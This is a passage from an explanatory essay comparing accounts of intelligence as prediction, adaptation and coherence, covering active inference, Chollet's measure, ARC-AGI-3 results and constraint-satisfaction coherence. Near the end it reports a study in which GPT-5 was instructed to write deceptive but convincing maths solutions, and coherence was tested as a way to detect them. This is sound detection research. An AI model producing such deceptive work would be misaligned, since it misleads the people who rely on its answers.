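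Gamez also describes a system that would score undeservedly high on his measure. It creates a large number of counters, adds 1 to each at every step, and predicts them perfectly. Each counter adds little to the score because it is so simple, but together they add a lot in every environment. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little statistical connection with the outside world.

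A newer version of the measure, from Gamez (2025), in *P*, sums the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment. He applied it to an agent in a virtual maze and another that predicts time series. He hopes eventually to rank people, animals and machines on a ratio scale, which would make it meaningful to call one "twice as intelligent" as another. The experiments show that one can calculate the measure, but not yet that its rankings across species make sense.

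Some indirect evidence links intelligence in people to prediction. Chen quotes Gamez's observation that in Raven's matrices, a test strongly linked to general intelligence, the examinee must work out which shape comes next. But working out the next shape also means finding one rule that fits all the shapes, so someone who defines intelligence by coherence could cite the same evidence.

### The Extended Predictive Hypothesis

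Chen imagines two people who correctly predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is nothing but prediction, they are equally intelligent, and so is a weather forecasting system that predicts as well as they do. He thinks most people would reject both conclusions. In another of his examples, someone realises halfway to school that she will be late and starts to run. Her ability to predict explains how she knows she will be late, but not why she runs.

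His Extended Predictive Hypothesis fills this gap by defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction." The benefit has to come from the prediction, so lucky gains don't count. Chen divides the ability into three parts:

- Spontaneous prediction is simulating what might happen without an outside trigger, as in planning a route. It relies on knowledge, reasoning and revising probabilities as news comes in.
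- Reactive prediction is the fast kind that makes someone jump out of the way of a truck. It relies on recognising patterns and ends when the event does.
- Gainability is the capacity to get good results out of predictions. It requires thinking of possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be.

In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. (Aristotle told much the same story about the philosopher Thales.) They made the same prediction, but the second person thought of a better use for it.

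This is closer to everyday usage, but it gives up some of the objectivity that made prediction attractive. Chen admits that whether an animal acts intelligently when it licks a wound depends on whether the observer thinks licking helps. He answers that the everyday concept of intelligence already includes subjective elements such as beliefs and desires. He also counts benefits to others, as when someone works hard to give her family a better life, so an observer needs to know what the agent values, just as with steering.

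Gamez's objection about the rock also applies here, since someone with no money can't reserve olive presses. Chen's proposed tests would partly answer it. He would put people and machines into the same simulated world with the same information and equal physical abilities. To test a laundry robot, the examiner would ask it when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, then measure how wet they were at the end.

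Chen concludes that current AI agents lack spontaneous prediction or gainability, and so do not yet count as intelligent, but he reports no tests of this. He describes systems that simply produce an output for each input, which fits an image classifier much better than a program that plans, acts and revises its plan over many steps.

### Active inference

Chen's account of intelligence includes benefit as well as prediction. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is meant to need only prediction, because it treats action as a way of making predictions come true.

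The idea that intelligence is the ability to predict is closely related to predictive processing, the theory that the brain has a generative model representing how causes in the world produce sensations. In this theory, higher levels of the brain send predictions down, and lower levels send back only the errors, much as a video file can store only what changes between frames. The brain weights each error by how precise it estimates the signal to be. Gamez, who is sympathetic to such theories, wrote in 2021 that there was "little evidence" for them, although they fit what researchers know about the brain.

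An agent can reduce a prediction error in two ways. It can change its model to fit the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit its model, which is action. Poth and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat, whose target temperature can be read as a prediction. When the room is colder than predicted, the thermostat turns on the heating instead of changing the prediction. In a mammal, the hypothalamus compares signals from temperature-sensitive neurons with a set value, and the body shivers or sweats to reduce the difference.

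The theory's central quantity is variational free energy:

F = −log2 p(o) + D

Here p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to its observation o, and −log2 p(o) is the surprise, the same number of bits as in the compression example. D measures how far the agent's current beliefs about the causes of the observation are from the best beliefs it could hold under its model. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. F is practical because an agent can calculate it from its own beliefs and model, while calculating the surprise directly would mean summing over every possible cause.

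Suppose a lizard's model gives a 90% chance that it is in the sun and 10% that it is in the shade. In the sun it feels warm 90% of the time, and in the shade it feels cold 90% of the time. Its model therefore gives an 82% chance of feeling warm and an 18% chance of feeling cold. Now it feels cold.

1. At first the lizard still believes with 90% confidence that it is in the sun. Its surprise is 2.5 bits and D is 0.5 bits, so F is 3 bits.
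2. It revises its belief. Given the cold, sun and shade are now equally likely. D falls to zero and F falls to 2.5 bits. Perception can do no more.
3. It moves and feels warm. Once it has updated its beliefs again, F is only 0.3 bits.

In the last step the lizard has brought about a chosen outcome, which is control, although the calculation includes only beliefs and probabilities.

Variational free energy applies to observations that the lizard already has. To choose between plans, it needs the expected free energy of each plan, which one can write as

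G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log2 probability of the resulting observations under the model)

A plan with a low G either lets the agent learn something about the world or leads to observations that are probable under its model. An agent that doesn't know where the food is may first look for a clue. Rats seem to do something similar. After exploring a Y-shaped maze, a rat begins to pause at the fork, and neurons in its hippocampus become active as if the rat were running ahead. Trying out the routes this way uses less energy than walking down both.

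Poth and colleagues build on this work, describing intelligent behaviour as adaptive control driven by reducing uncertainty. They call a prediction accurate if it is close to the truth on average and narrow enough to act on. How accurate it needs to be depends on the animal's body and surroundings. For example, a tick waiting on a plant drops when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off. If it misses, it must use a lot of energy to climb back up. Poth and colleagues criticise Gamez's account for ignoring that, unlike machines, living things face such consequences.

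### The dark room

According to the free-energy theory, organisms try to minimise surprise. Critics object that an organism could do this by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there, since it could predict perfectly that nothing would happen. They call this the dark room problem. A person who stayed in the room would starve, and few people would call that intelligent.

In 2012, Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied that surprise is relative to a model. The lizard's model gives cold only an 18% chance, so each cold moment in a burrow carries 2.5 bits of surprise, however monotonous the burrow is. An animal whose model makes food, warmth and company probable will find hunger in a dark room very surprising and will leave. Expected free energy gives a second reason to leave, since the animal can learn nothing more from a room it has already explored.

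The first reply works only if the lizard keeps "predicting" warmth whatever the evidence. After a thousand cold readings, an ordinary forecaster would raise the probability of cold, and she would do better under a proper scoring rule. Evolution can explain why the lizard doesn't do the same, because lizards that stayed cold left few descendants. But an expectation that evidence cannot change is a goal, even if it appears in the equations as a probability. If the lizard's model gave cold an 82% chance instead, the lizard would move into the shade under the same equations.

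Active inference therefore shows how one formula can describe both prediction and control, but it does not reduce control to accurate prediction. The information-gain term doesn't remove the need for a goal either. It leads an animal to explore, but once the animal knows its surroundings well, only its preferences can make it eat.

### Prediction without grounding

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that prediction is necessary for intelligence but not enough, because intelligence also requires motivation, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Grounding gives symbols a consistent meaning by tying them to things outside the symbols. The paper claims that prediction is the only one of the four requirements that can be met without grounding. Its evidence is that language models trained to predict text can pass the Turing test.

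The other three need grounding for different reasons. Motivation means ranking some states of the world above others, while a pure predictor ranks possible continuations only by how likely they are. Learning from experience requires the same ranking and a way of moving towards better states. They argue that an understanding of causes comes from acting and seeing what changes. For example, someone who has only watched barometers can predict storms from a falling needle, but has to push the needle down to find out that this doesn't cause a storm.

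Soares and Yudkowsky argue that predicting the physical world well sometimes requires steering. For example, one may have to design an experiment, then change the plan halfway through because the experiment needs stronger magnets. They count even deciding what to think about next as a kind of steering.

Ma and Narayanan argue that none of this requires a body. They imagine a language-model agent that has to earn a certain sum of money on the internet. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each brings in and does more of what pays, while a person transfers the money and helps the agent get past websites that block bots. Poth and colleagues give more weight to the body. A ballet dancer learning salsa can draw on her sense of balance and timing, whereas a language model may know a lot of dance theory without being able to predict how a body should move. Ma and Narayanan accept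 that physical intuition may require a body but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends heavily on the list they start from. Agüera y Arcas, who equates intelligence with prediction, has no reason to accept motivation as a separate requirement. Their claim about causes doesn't depend on the list in the same way, but it is open to doubt. People learn from books that smoking causes cancer without running a trial, because books report what happened when others investigated. A predictor trained on such reports might learn about causes in the same way. Experiments can test Ma and Narayanan's claim that, without interaction, it could not generalise beyond its training.

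## Intelligence as adaptation

Stockfish doesn't learn from playing, so it plays no better in its thousandth game than in its first. To someone who defines intelligence as adaptation, this matters more than how well it plays, because they judge a system's intelligence by how it changes when it meets new conditions.

### Piaget's conservation task

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, quoted by Wang, called intelligence "the most highly developed form of mental adaptation". Piaget thought that children adapt using schemes, patterns of action or thought that they apply to many situations. A child either fits a new situation into a scheme she already has (assimilation) or, if it doesn't fit, changes the scheme (accommodation). Equilibration restores the balance between the two after a conflict.

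In his best-known task, an adult fills two identical glasses to the same level, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The adult then pours one glass into a taller, narrower one while she watches. Piaget's account of how her answers change over the following months or years goes roughly like this:

1. She looks only at the height and says that the tall glass holds more. She has assimilated it to the scheme "higher means more", which worked for the identical glasses.
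2. With a very narrow glass, she notices the width. Another scheme, "wider means more", now gives the opposite answer.
3. She wavers, saying "more" when she looks at the height and "less" when she looks at the width.
4. She starts to think about the pouring itself. What the water gained in height it lost in width, and pouring it back would undo the change. The two schemes become parts of a new one, in which the amount stays the same.

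The conflict between the schemes causes the change. A child who had only the height scheme could apply it to every glass and would have no reason to revise it. But conflict doesn't guarantee progress. Piaget observed that children sometimes ignore whatever doesn't fit their answer.

In the 1970s Piaget's colleagues Bärbel Inhelder, Hermine Sinclair and Magali Bovet tried to produce such conflicts through training. Children who already wavered improved much more than children who saw no problem. This fits Piaget's theory, but the wavering children may have been close to understanding anyway. Some children may also fail the usual task because they assume that an adult who changes something on purpose and asks again wants a new answer. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson found that many more children answered correctly when a "naughty" teddy bear seemed to disturb a row of counters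 by accident.

### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang thinks a system has to adapt because it never has enough knowledge or time to solve all its problems perfectly. He divides this shortage into three conditions, and each of them excludes some systems from being intelligent:

- Finite: the system's speed and memory are roughly constant, so it has to manage them. This excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computing power.
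- Real-time: new tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. This excludes a program that handles one problem at a time and takes as long as it needs.
- Open: there is no limit on the content of the tasks, as long as they arrive in a form the system can take in. This excludes a chess engine, as well as any system that copes by accepting only the tasks it can already do.

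The change must also happen within one system's lifetime and depend on its experience. This excludes evolution, in which variations arise regardless of an organism's experience and selection keeps some of them. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. A lookup table of any size therefore has no intelligence.

Wang's definition counts attempts to adapt, whether or not they succeed. A shopkeeper who orders more umbrellas after a wet month has adapted even if the next month is dry, because she made reasonable use of what she knew. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the reply to Wang, argues that giving success more weight would bring his definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

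Wang argues that adaptive systems do better when the environment changes but the past is still a fair guide to the future. Instinct is simpler and more efficient when nothing changes, and neither instinct nor intelligence works when everything changes unpredictably.

He also doubts that a fixed set of problems can measure intelligence in machines. IQ tests work for people because people start with similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. But an engineer could build a computer that does well on an IQ test and can't learn anything.

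### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offers a way of measuring that takes this into account. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that developers can buy skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in the knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are whatever the system has before training starts. Roughly, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

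value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet calculates the last three terms by comparing the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter do for universal intelligence. He starts with the shortest program that performs the task to a required standard.

- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system received in training, as a share of the same program. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, but a slow learner who still needs it has to count it.
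- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet explains the difficulty term with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. Chollet does not equate intelligence with finding the shortest description of the data, because that description may leave out something the system will need later.

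The formula can rank a less skilled system above a more skilled one. Two programs might both reach the standard of a club player in a new board game. Developers wrote most of the strategy into the first program, a specialist. The second, a learner, started with little built in and had to encounter some situations twice.

| | Specialist | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.1 | 1.1 |
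| Generalisation difficulty | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The learner scores ten times as high as the specialist on Chollet's measure for this game. This holds even if the specialist keeps improving and wins every match between them, because Chollet compares systems at a skill level both can reach. The specialist's strength mostly reflects what its developers knew.

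Chollet acknowledges that someone must choose the tasks and their values. He rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of a single scale for all minds and proposes human tasks as the reference, because human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, for example, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. The program lengths in his formula cannot be computed in general and depend on the reference machine, so he needed a practical test.

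### ARC-AGI-3

The result was ARC-AGI, a series of tests that rely only on knowledge most people have from early childhood, such as the fact that objects persist and agents pursue goals, and a basic understanding of small numbers and simple shapes. The tasks avoid language and learned symbols, even arrows. In the first two versions, the test-taker works out the rule behind a few static examples. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts the player in an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, so they have to discover its rules and goal by acting.

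The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scorers divide the number of actions a person takes on each level by the number the AI takes, then square the result. An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns no extra credit, and thinking between actions does not lower the score.

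People solved all 135 environments. The best AI score The Decoder reported at the release was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scores then rose quickly. The table lists scores from the standard harness, the software that all the models play through under the same conditions, separately from scores from set-ups that use a company's own tools for managing the model's memory.

| Model | Standard harness | With the company's memory tools |
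|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (at the March release) | 0.37% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a company adapter, and that a team called Tufa Labs has won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

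These scores measure how efficiently a model learns during the game. With its company's memory tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. The median person is an easier standard than the second-best of ten first-time players, the standard The Decoder described at the release, but the change is still very large.

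Much of the difference between the two columns comes from memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move would also need more moves. The foundation keeps the standard harness to compare companies fairly, and believes a truly general system should succeed even there. Chollet accepts memory settings that are available to everyone and weren't developed for the test. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's tools, so a score reflects both the model and its set-up.

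The score counts actions in the game, which are only one part of Chollet's denominator. It leaves out priors, which for a language model include everything it learned in training. In 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence* held that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. By that rule, a high score doesn't show that Astra is more intelligent than the people who took longer, since those people had years of ordinary experience but no comparable preparation.

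Some evidence suggests that preparation affects benchmark scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making its first move, but it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

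*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The uneven results on Witness strengthen this objection. The foundation itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not call Astra generally intelligent. The action count also leaves out cost, which is another kind of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems of similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost.

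The rise therefore shows that leading models can now learn certain unfamiliar games from very few actions. To judge how efficiently they acquired that ability, one would also have to count what went into their training.

### Adaptation for whose sake?

In an ARC game, the designers decide what counts as winning. The psychologist Robert Sternberg at first let each person decide what counts as success. In an interview that Legg and Hutter collected, he defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own society, which is close to defining intelligence as control. He later turned to "adaptive intelligence". In Chen's summary of this view, all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation.

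Sternberg's book *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) criticises IQ tests on these grounds. He argues that average scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century while people seriously damaged the climate they depend on. A mine owner who grows rich by poisoning his town's river may be successfully intelligent but not adaptively intelligent. This distinction matches a common feeling that cleverness can be stupid in the long run. But applying it requires deciding whose survival counts and over what period, and people who agree on all the facts about the mine could still disagree about that.

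Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, leading figures in enactivism, look for the standard in the organism itself. Enactivism treats cognition as something a living being does to keep itself going. A cell must constantly rebuild its own membrane and molecules or die, so some things are good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that can live on it. When a bacterium swims towards more sugar, it treats the sugar as food, which enactivists call sense-making.

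This could be a source of the goals that active inference has to assume and that Legg and Hutter's environments supply from outside. Critics can reply that engineers have built machines that keep themselves within limits. Ashby's 1948 homeostat changed its wiring at random whenever certain readings went out of range, until it found an arrangement that kept them steady. Enactivists answer that nothing was at stake for the homeostat, because it would have remained the same machine if the readings had never settled.

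By the enactivist standard, a bacterium makes sense of its world and GPT-6 Astra does not, although only Astra can learn a new game. This is not absurd, because enactivists are explaining cognition in general. Their account may explain why anything matters to an organism, but it gives no obvious way to rank two organisms by intelligence.

### Is adaptation just control over a longer period?

Legg and Hutter think a definition based on goals already covers learning and adaptation, because an agent needs both to succeed in many environments. Wang's later wording is close to theirs. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the ability of an information system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources."

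The board game shows how far the reduction works. Suppose the specialist wins 90% of its games against club players, while the learner wins 10% of its first 20 games and 70% after that. Over 200 games, the specialist wins 180 and the learner 128. If the rules change after the first 100 games and the specialist can't relearn, it wins only 10% of the rest and finishes with 100 wins. The learner starts again, improves as before and finishes with 116.

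Measuring control over a longer period therefore also favours the system that adapts, provided conditions change often enough. If they don't, the two definitions rank the systems differently however long the period is. The specialist keeps winning more games, but the learner still scores higher on Chollet's formula, which deducts what the developers put in. Adaptation and control also differ in the case of Wang's umbrella seller, who adapts but loses money. The objection succeeds against the idea that adaptation is valuable apart from its results, but it doesn't show that adaptation and control are the same quantity.

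### Does mere persistence count?

If adapting means continuing to exist, a stone adapts better than any animal. Frosini's use of lifetime as a measure is open to this objection, and so is Sternberg's appeal to biological adaptation, because bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years.

Wang can exclude the stone because experience doesn't change how it behaves. Di Paolo made a related point about living things in 2005. A system that merely holds together is either intact or gone, which gives no basis for distinguishing slight danger from serious danger. He therefore required adaptivity, meaning that the organism detects when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and acts to move away from them. This requirement excludes a stone but not a person who does this skilfully and still dies young.

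The sequoia and the gut bacterium *E. coli* are harder to exclude, because both adapt within their lifetimes to what has happened to them. The sequoia alters its growth in response to light and injury. *E. coli* compares the sugar around it now with the level a few seconds earlier and changes how it swims. Neither can take on a new kind of task, so both fail Wang's condition of openness. Without that condition, a definition based on adaptation would have to count them as slightly intelligent.

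## Intelligence as coherence

As far as anyone knows, neither a sequoia nor a gut bacterium holds beliefs that could support or contradict one another. Someone who defines intelligence as coherence can therefore leave both out, because on this view a mind is intelligent to the extent that its beliefs fit together. (Goal consistency, which concerns whether behaviour fits one stable set of goals, is a separate matter.)

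### Vieira's proposal

Armando Vieira, writing on a University of Tartu blog, claims that the brain maximises coherence rather than minimising error. In his view, a lookup table with no errors still cannot think because it lacks a model in which some things explain others. Someone who sees a photograph of a giraffe with zebra stripes knows at once that something is wrong, without having memorised a list of impossible animals. The stripes don't fit what she knows about species and inheritance.

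Vieira proposes three principles for building AI:

- Coherence over correctness: a system should ask whether something makes sense before asking whether it is accurate, and should prefer one elegant explanation to many separate corrections.
- Energy efficiency: the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't think hard about everything. It deals quickly with whatever fits its model and saves its effort for what doesn't.
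- Learning from invariants: a system should learn from what never changes, such as the fact that causes come before effects, and not from examples that people have labelled.

The okapi poses a problem for the first principle. In 1901, zoologists who had seen only pieces of its striped skin classed it with the horses. Its skull then showed that it was related to the giraffe. Someone relying on their sense of what fits would have had good reason to doubt that a striped relative of the giraffe existed, but would have been wrong to rule it out.

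The third principle relies on error more than Vieira admits. He says people discover invariants because a violation clashes with their predictions. Such a clash is a prediction error, so a brain that learned this way would be reducing error. His argument works better against learning from labelled examples than against prediction.

### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Vieira doesn't say how to measure coherence. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give an exact definition. They use it to explain many kinds of inference, from seeing an ambiguous picture to judging a scientific theory, and do not offer it as a definition of intelligence. It works in four steps:

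1. List the elements, such as beliefs or hypotheses.
2. Put a positive constraint between two elements that fit together and a negative constraint between two that conflict. Give each constraint a weight.
3. Divide the elements into accepted and rejected. This satisfies a positive constraint if both elements are on the same side, and a negative constraint if they are on opposite sides.
4. Add up the weights of the satisfied constraints. The most coherent division is the one with the highest total.

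For scientific hypotheses, the constraints come from the theory in Thagard's 1989 paper *Explanatory coherence*. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains. It conflicts with any hypothesis that contradicts it or competes to explain the same evidence.

Suppose a woman wakes to find her lawn wet (E1) and the street wet (E2). Rain (H1) would explain both, while her sprinkler (H2) would explain only the lawn. Each of these three explanatory links has a weight of 2. The sprinkler rarely runs on rainy nights, so the two hypotheses conflict, and that conflict has a weight of 3. Each observation she accepts adds 1 point.

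| What she accepts besides the evidence | Evidence | Links | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Rain and sprinkler | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Sprinkler only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

She concludes that it rained. But if the sprinkler is on a timer and runs in any weather, the conflict between the two hypotheses might weigh only 1. Rain alone would score 7, and both hypotheses together would score 8. Accepting the sprinkler as well as the rain adds the 2 points for explaining the lawn and subtracts the weight of the conflict, so she keeps both whenever the conflict weighs less than 2.

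Maximising coherence therefore sometimes means accepting two hypotheses that conflict. This does no harm here, because it can rain while a sprinkler is running. But if someone gave a low weight to the conflict between two hypotheses that can't both be true, the method would also accept both. Thagard and Verbeurgt treat the constraints as desirable, not strictly required, and they note that a theory of truth might need a stricter rule. Their method also checks claims only in pairs, so it would find no conflict among "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Anna", because any two of these can be true together.

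The result depends on weights that someone has to choose. In the sprinkler case, changing one weight changed the conclusion. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, observe that researchers have almost always built these networks by hand. Huntsman and Thomas generated sets of statements from known networks and asked language models to reconstruct the networks from the text. Models designed for reasoning gave promising results. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts the statements and a separate program finds the most coherent division. This makes the method easier to use, but it leaves much of the judgement to the language model.

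### The difficulty of maximising coherence

Four elements allow only 16 divisions, few enough to check one by one. A hundred elements allow 2^100, or more than a million trillion trillion. Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that there is probably no fast method that always finds the best division. Their proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. This is the same as a coherence problem in which every constraint is a conflict. Nobody has found a fast method that solves every case of MAX CUT, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

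One shortcut is to consider the elements one at a time and put each on the side that adds more points. If the woman starts with the evidence and then considers rain, she finds the best division. But if she starts by ruling out the sprinkler, rejecting the wet lawn as well earns 2 points, because the sprinkler and the lawn are then on the same side, while accepting it earns only 1. She ends up with a score of 8 and denies that her lawn is wet. Thagard and Verbeurgt think people may reason this way to some extent.

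They prefer a neural network in which each element is a unit. Positive constraints are links through which two units excite each other, and negative constraints are links through which they inhibit each other. All the units start with the same slight activation and repeatedly adjust to their neighbours until they settle. The units that end up active stand for the accepted elements. The network can get stuck on a good division that isn't the best one, and it may never settle. But Thagard's program ECHO settled within 200 rounds on every case he tried, including cases from legal reasoning and the history of science with more than 150 statements.

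Another algorithm guarantees at least 87.8% of the highest possible total, but a division that scores close to the maximum can involve quite different beliefs from the best division. In the sprinkler case, the division in which the woman denies that her lawn is wet scores 8 points out of 9, or 88.9%, so the guarantee would allow it.

In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright finds conceptual confusions in this model as an explanation of how people reason. One difficulty is that if people rely on shortcuts, they don't actually maximise coherence, and would do so only with unlimited time. Vieira's claim that the brain maximises coherence is therefore at best an idealisation.

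### Harmony theory

Thagard and Verbeurgt derived their definition from earlier work on neural networks, in which researchers measured how well the active units fitted together and called this "harmony". In *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, Smolensky (1986) had built a theory of the mind around the idea.

In one of Smolensky's examples, a restaurant customer gets a headache and asks the waitress for an aspirin. The customer has never had a headache in a restaurant before, so he can't be following a stored plan. Smolensky suggests that memory consists of small fragments, which he calls knowledge atoms, and that the mind assembles them into a new plan when it needs one. It can use the same process to fill in the missing details of a partial description. In the simplest version, harmony is the number of agreements between the active fragments and the description, minus the number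 of disagreements. The network searches for the combination of fragments and missing details that gives the most harmony.

Harmony is also an estimate of probability:

probability is proportional to e^(H/T)

Here H is the harmony of a possible completion and T is a setting called the computational temperature. Suppose a blot covers part of the last letter of a word that begins WOR, and the letter could be K or R. If K has a harmony of 3 and R a harmony of 1, the network gives K about 7 times the probability of R at T = 1, and about 55 times at T = 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, the network settles on the most harmonious reading.

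For Smolensky, the most coherent completion is the one the system predicts to be most probable, given what it has learned from its environment. This makes it hard to treat coherence and prediction as rivals, as Vieira does.

High harmony does not guarantee a correct structure. In *Harmony Networks Do Not Work*, Gourley showed that harmony networks, which supporters claimed could build parse trees (diagrams of how the parts of a sentence fit together), also construct many outputs that are not valid parse trees.

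### The isolation objection

According to what philosophers call the isolation objection, a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still be cut off from the world. A well-plotted novel, for example, is coherent but not true.

The exact definition makes this problem worse. If the woman gets no points for accepting observations, her best conclusion, that it rained and the sprinkler was off, scores 7. She also scores 7 if she reverses every judgement and concludes that the sprinkler ran, no rain fell, and neither the lawn nor the street is wet. Swapping the accepted and rejected elements never changes which pairs are on the same side, so every division ties with its opposite.

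Thagard replies by giving evidence priority. If each accepted observation earns 1 point, the sensible conclusion scores 9 and its opposite still scores 7. Thagard and Verbeurgt hold that a belief is true if it corresponds to a world outside the mind. They think such a world best explains why scientists can replicate one another's experiments and why experiments often give unwelcome results. Observations come partly from causal contact with that world, so hypotheses that fit them have some chance of being true. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that this reply is harder to extend to ethics, where it is less obvious what would serve as observations.

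A person can give observations priority and still reject some of them. In 2011 physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected a mistake, because the result conflicted with so much else they believed, and a badly connected cable turned out to be part of the cause. But a conspiracy theorist dismisses awkward evidence in much the same way. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much weight observations deserve, and that weight has to be set before a coherence score can be calculated. Thagard therefore answers the objection by adding a standard that doesn't come from coherence.

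Experiments with language models show the objection in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for getting answers from a model when correct answers are scarce or missing. Researchers asked the model to judge whether statements in a dataset called LIAR were factually correct. With every method but one, its labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth, so labels can evidently follow a consistent pattern other than the one researchers want.

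*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a simpler failure. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, looks mainly for labels that predict one another well. Researchers tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they didn't tell the model this rule. The method did no better than guessing. Coherence can draw out what a system already knows, but it can't supply a preference the system has no information about.

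### Coherence and accuracy

An incoherent set of beliefs must contain some error, though a coherent set may also be false. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) base a proof on this idea in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They call a model coherent if it gives the same answer to questions that mean the same thing, and they correct an incoherent model by replacing it with the nearest coherent one.

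Suppose a model gives "yes" a 90% chance under one wording of a question and a 50% chance under another. The nearest coherent answer, by squared distance, is 70% for both. The table shows the total squared error for three possible correct answers.

| Correct probability of "yes" | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The error falls by 0.08 whatever the correct answer is, provided it is the same for both versions. This is an argument for coherence, because the model improves without being given the correct answer. But the last row shows that the improvement can matter little, since the model's answers are now consistent but still badly wrong.

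*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence more broadly, as how well a system's answers to different questions predict one another. In its example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the more coherent pair of answers.

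Qiu and colleagues tested whether this kind of coherence reveals dishonesty. GPT-5 solved groups of about five related maths problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to be wrong but convincing. A much smaller model then judged the solutions. It gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities when it judged each solution separately, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group supported one another. The researchers suggest that anyone making a deceptive argument has to avoid certain truths, so the argument fits badly with related work. They call their experiments preliminary, and it isn't clear that the method would detect a model that had learned to deceive without instructions.

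In another of their tests, a small language model repeatedly revised each of its answers to fit the others. Its accuracy on new school maths questions rose from about 30% to 40%, although nobody gave it correct solutions.

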